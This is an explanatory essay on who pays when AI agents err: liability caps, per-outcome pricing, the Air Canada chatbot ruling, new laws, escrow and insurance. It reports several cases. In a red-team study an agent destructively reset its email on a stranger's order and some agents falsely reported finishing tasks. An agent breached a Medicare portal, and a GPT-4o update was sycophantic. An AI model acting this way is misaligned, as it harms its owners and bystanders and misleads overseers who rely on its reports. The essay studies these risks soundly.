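Suppose a consumer asks an AI assistant to book a flight home, and it spends $900 on the wrong one. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for whatever its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must set suitable limits, review what the agent does, monitor their accounts and promptly take up any mistake they find with their bank or payment provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for Claude's actions and require them to accept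 that these "may not be error free or operate as you intended".

A user who asks the developer for the money will face a limit on the developer's liability. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the limit for its consumers. Businesses sign different contracts, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or OpenAI's services agreement. The table uses the May 2025 version of the OpenAI agreement. Its last column assumes that a consumer has paid $20 a month for a year and a business has paid $50,000 in the same period.

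| Contract | Limit on the developer's liability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | $240 |
| Anthropic, consumers | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | $120 |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' payments | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' payments | $50,000 |

The limits apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for consumers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The limits also cap liability without guaranteeing any payment. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability even for direct losses, so the traveller would get nothing unless the law overrode that exclusion. The subscription fee isn't refundable either, with a few exceptions such as refunds required by law.

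The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's legal costs. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to protect business customers against claims that the service infringes a third party's intellectual property. Neither promise covers a customer's loss when an agent overpays for something. OpenAI in turn requires business customers to cover claims about the applications they build on its models, and Anthropic requires even consumers to cover its costs from claims arising from their use of Claude.

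Suppose a software firm pays a developer $50,000 a year and offers a purchasing assistant to 1,000 shops. The model's inconsistent choices cost each shop $200 a year, or $200,000 in all. Even if every shop recovered its losses from the software firm, the firm could recover at most $50,000 from the developer. If the shops' losses doubled, the developer would still owe no more than $50,000.

The actual bill would probably be much lower than $50,000. The business contracts exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and the two sides could argue at length about whether overpaying for paper is an indirect loss.

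Customers would also have to claim separately, because OpenAI's consumer terms and Anthropic's business terms both rule out class actions, in which many people sue together. Few people will go to arbitration over $200, let alone $1. Separate claims also make it harder to discover that an agent treats customers inconsistently, because no judge or lawyer sees their tasks side by side.

OpenAI makes an exception when the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 substantially similar claims within 90 days. A single arbitrator then hears up to 50 of them together. This could help customers who all overpaid because they had mentioned a large budget, but it wouldn't help with a cycle in which only one customer, like Tess, has a complaint.

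### Paying only for finished tasks

Some deployers take on more of the risk by charging only when their agent succeeds. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, costs $49 a month for up to 50 outcomes and $0.99 for each one after that, with no charge for failed attempts. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company usually charges nothing if its agent leaves a conversation unresolved.

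This gives the deployer a good reason to make its agent more capable. If the computing for a conversation costs 30 cents, the deployer makes 69 cents when the agent succeeds and loses 30 cents when it fails. The news site Salesforce Ben points out that the arrangement moves considerable risk onto Sierra, but asks who decides whether a result was good enough to charge for.

Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. If a customer gives up in frustration, the conversation still counts as resolved unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation later, Fin cancels the charge.

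Suppose two customers ask a shop's agent how long they have to return a printer, and it tells one 30 days and the other 90. Both thank it and leave, so the deployer earns a 99-cent fee for each conversation. If the shop's policy is 30 days, the second customer may try to return the printer after two months, and either the customer or the shop will have to bear the loss, while the deployer can lose at most its 99-cent fee.

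Paying per outcome has the same weakness as training that scores each task separately. It rewards the agent for satisfying each customer, but nobody has to check whether its answers to different customers agree. It can also reward outcomes that benefit the business paying for the agent but may not benefit the customer. Sierra's examples of a successful outcome include an upsell and a "saved cancellation", where the agent persuades someone not to cancel.

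### A chatbot's promise in court

The best-known ruling on who pays for a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the chatbot, passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But its message linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference between the regular and bereavement fares.

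Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the site against another.

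Moffatt paid $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars for flights that should have cost $979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. A vendor charging Air Canada Fin's rates would probably have earned 99 cents from the conversation that led to the award.

It is unclear how far the ruling would help customers who have agreed to terms like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-written exclusion would have worked.

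The case also provides little evidence about whether paying damages changes a company's behaviour. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. So Moffatt's complaint prompted this response, not the damages. The planned update concerned one wrong answer and wouldn't have affected how the chatbot handled other subjects, such as lost luggage.

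To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline had carelessly given inaccurate information, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Moffatt did not have to show that the chatbot was inconsistent. If it had told another passenger the correct rule, that passenger would have had no claim, and Moffatt's claim would have been no stronger. Rulings like this can still make a chatbot more consistent, because the airline has only one bereavement policy and every correction moves the answers towards it. They are much less useful when there is no right answer. For example, if an agent sells a desk for one customer at $5 and buys a similar one for another at $7, nobody has made a false statement, and both customers may have agreed to the price.

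### New rules in California and Europe

California has since barred defendants from blaming an AI that acted on its own. The law, AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* connects the law to Air Canada's argument about the chatbot.

AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which covers all the main parties to an agent's work. If a shop's purchasing agent harms a paper merchant and the merchant sues, the shop, the deployer and the developer can't defend themselves by saying that the agent did it.

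The law removes one defence but doesn't create a new right to sue. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. In a dispute over inconsistent choices, all three arguments could be strong. The developer could say that nobody would have expected a loss from a single ordinary-looking swap. The deployer could blame the developer's model, and both could blame the customer for not supervising the agent. The law also doesn't cancel the liability limits in the developers' contracts.

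The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude this liability towards an injured person. The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, so it has yet to produce any rulings.

However, it covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, and excludes property and data used only for work. It doesn't cover someone who simply paid too much. If an agent's inconsistent choices led to a fire in a customer's kitchen, the customer could claim for the kitchen. A customer who lost $90 on a laptop because the agent bargained less hard would have to rely on some other law.

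### Escrow and insurance

If neither the developer nor the deployer has to pay, someone could still sell the customer a guarantee. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies. The researchers argue that safer models make failures less likely but can't guarantee that a particular customer won't lose money, so fixed rules should determine what happens to the money when an agent fails.

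In Lichtenberg's example, a user asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent makes an unauthorised bet and loses it all. The proposal has three layers of protection:

- **Escrow** holds the agent's fee until somebody verifies that it has done the job. If the fee was $20, the user gets back $20.
- **Collateral** is money that the provider of the agent must put up before the agent can touch the user's funds.
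- **Underwriting** brings in a third party that charges a premium and repays the user if the agent fails.

Escrow is enough for a job like making slides, where the user risks little more than the fee. The other two layers matter when the agent handles the user's money. The researchers compare their proposal to performance bonds in construction and margin requirements in financial markets.

An insurer that covers many customers sees more losses than any one of them, and its premiums could put pressure on developers. Suppose claims average $3 per task with one model and $1 with another. The insurer can charge $2 more per task to cover the first model, which gives deployers a reason to switch to the second or complain to the first model's developer. Customers don't have to understand what is wrong with the first model, but they do have to notice their losses and make a claim, which they often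 won't. The insurer also may not learn whether inconsistency or incompetence caused the difference.

The researchers expect that pricing these risks accurately will be the main bottleneck. One difficulty is that many customers' agents may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 purchases, each with a 1% chance of going wrong and costing $200. Its expected claims are $20,000. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about $2,000, so the total will rarely be far from $20,000. But if a single fault would make all the purchases go wrong together, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $2 million. The expected cost is the same, but the standard deviation is about $199,000.

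An insurer therefore has a strong reason to find out whether a model's mistakes tend to happen at the same time, and this could lead it to compare tasks that customers never see side by side. But it would be looking for faults that harm many customers at once. An agent that gets one customer $1 too much and another $1 too little creates only small, scattered claims, which are the easiest kind to insure.

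Insurance for AI is still developing. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for AI products that perform worse than expected. If the insurer sets the expected performance by testing the agent when the policy starts, an agent that was already inconsistent then could remain so without triggering a payment.

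### Costs for owners and bystanders

Incident reports show who bears the costs of an agent's mistakes when nobody has arranged a guarantee. They are not evidence about inconsistent choices across tasks, because the agents in them mostly failed for other reasons, such as obeying the wrong person.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a memory, an email account and its own virtual computer, and people other than its owner could also talk to it.

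In the first case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. When Ash revealed that the secret existed, Natalie told it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after she had approved the step twice, it reset its whole email set-up and lost access to its mail. The secret may still not have been safe, because Ash never properly checked that the information was gone.

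Chris bore the cost, although Natalie gave the order. He could repair the email set-up and tell Ash to ignore strangers, but he couldn't change the model. Shapira and colleagues explain that owners shape an agent through its instructions, permissions and settings, while the company that supplies the model shapes it through training.

A smaller case shows how owners usually deal with such problems. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, but it kept answering messages it had already answered. They first had it devise a way to track its replies, then told it to respond only to unread messages. These changes improved how the agent handled email without changing the model.

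The study wasn't meant to measure how often agents fail, and it let strangers talk to the agents, which the software's makers advise against. But several agents also reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't, and an owner who believes such a report won't complain to anyone.

Sometimes the people affected have nothing to do with the agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government bore the cost of responding, though it was neither the agent's principal nor its developer.

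Bystanders haven't agreed to the developer's terms, so a $100 limit on liability doesn't bind them. A developer could therefore owe more to a stranger than to a long-time customer. If the agent was working for a business, though, the developer may be able to pass the cost on to that business through an indemnity. Bystanders are also even less likely than customers to know which model was involved or what it has done elsewhere.

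### What each payer can see and change

A loss can make a model more consistent only if whoever bears it can see a pattern across tasks and either change the model or persuade someone else to. The four main payers compare as follows.

| Who pays | Bears losses from many tasks? | Can tell inconsistency from ordinary error? | Can change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single consumer | No, only a few | Rarely | No |
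| A company running thousands of tasks | Yes, its own | Yes, if it compares its records | Usually not, but it can change instructions or switch models |
| An insurer | Yes, if customers claim | Perhaps, if the claims are detailed enough | No, but it can charge more |
| The developer | Only in part, because of liability limits | Yes, by rerunning tasks | Yes |

Consumers are in the worst position. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) note that individual users can do little to customise an agent beyond rewording its instructions, while those with more money, data and skill can adapt a model to their needs. They also warn that an agent may serve the interests of "shadow principals", such as advertisers or its provider, without its user knowing. A consumer who overpays can't easily tell whether the agent was careless,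 inconsistent or working partly for someone else.

A company that runs thousands of tasks for itself is the closest real equivalent to the trader in the money-pump argument, because it bears all the losses and can judge every task by the same standard. If its agents overpay by $1 on each of 20,000 orders a year, it loses $20,000, which is enough to justify having someone review the records.

When a company loses money because its AI agent behaves inconsistently, its easiest remedy is to change the agent's instructions or add a price check, but this doesn't help other companies that use the same model. Some companies could adapt their own copy of the model, but this wouldn't change the version everyone else uses. The company might also prefer to keep quiet about the problem if its competitors are losing money in the same way.

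The developer is unlikely to find the problem in the company's records by itself. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may not train models on business customers' content, and OpenAI promised in its May 2025 agreement not to use such content to improve its services without the customer's consent. Both can use feedback that a customer chooses to send. A company that reported the fault, with an example the developer could rerun, would therefore help every other customer.

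The rules for consumers are almost the reverse. Both developers can train on a consumer's conversations unless the consumer opts out, and Anthropic can still use any conversation the consumer has rated. So developers can learn most freely from the customers who lose the least and are least likely to notice. Training on a thumbs-up from someone who is happy with a bad deal may even teach the model to repeat it.

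### When complaints changed a model

User complaints have led a developer to change a model for all its users at least once, though they were about flattery rather than lost money. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. Users soon complained and posted examples of its absurd praise online.

OpenAI described its response in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first changed the instructions that ChatGPT received with every conversation, which reduced the sycophancy without altering the model. On April 28, it began replacing the updated GPT-4o with the previous version, which changed the model for everyone who used ChatGPT, whatever they used it for.

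OpenAI's explanation also shows how ratings of separate conversations can mislead a developer. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later thought this had weakened other signals that limited sycophancy. Before the release, the update did well in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

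To get rid of the flattery, OpenAI went back to an older model instead of training a new one to give consistent answers. This probably also removed some conflicts between the model's answers to different users, but any other conflicts in the older model's choices came back with it.
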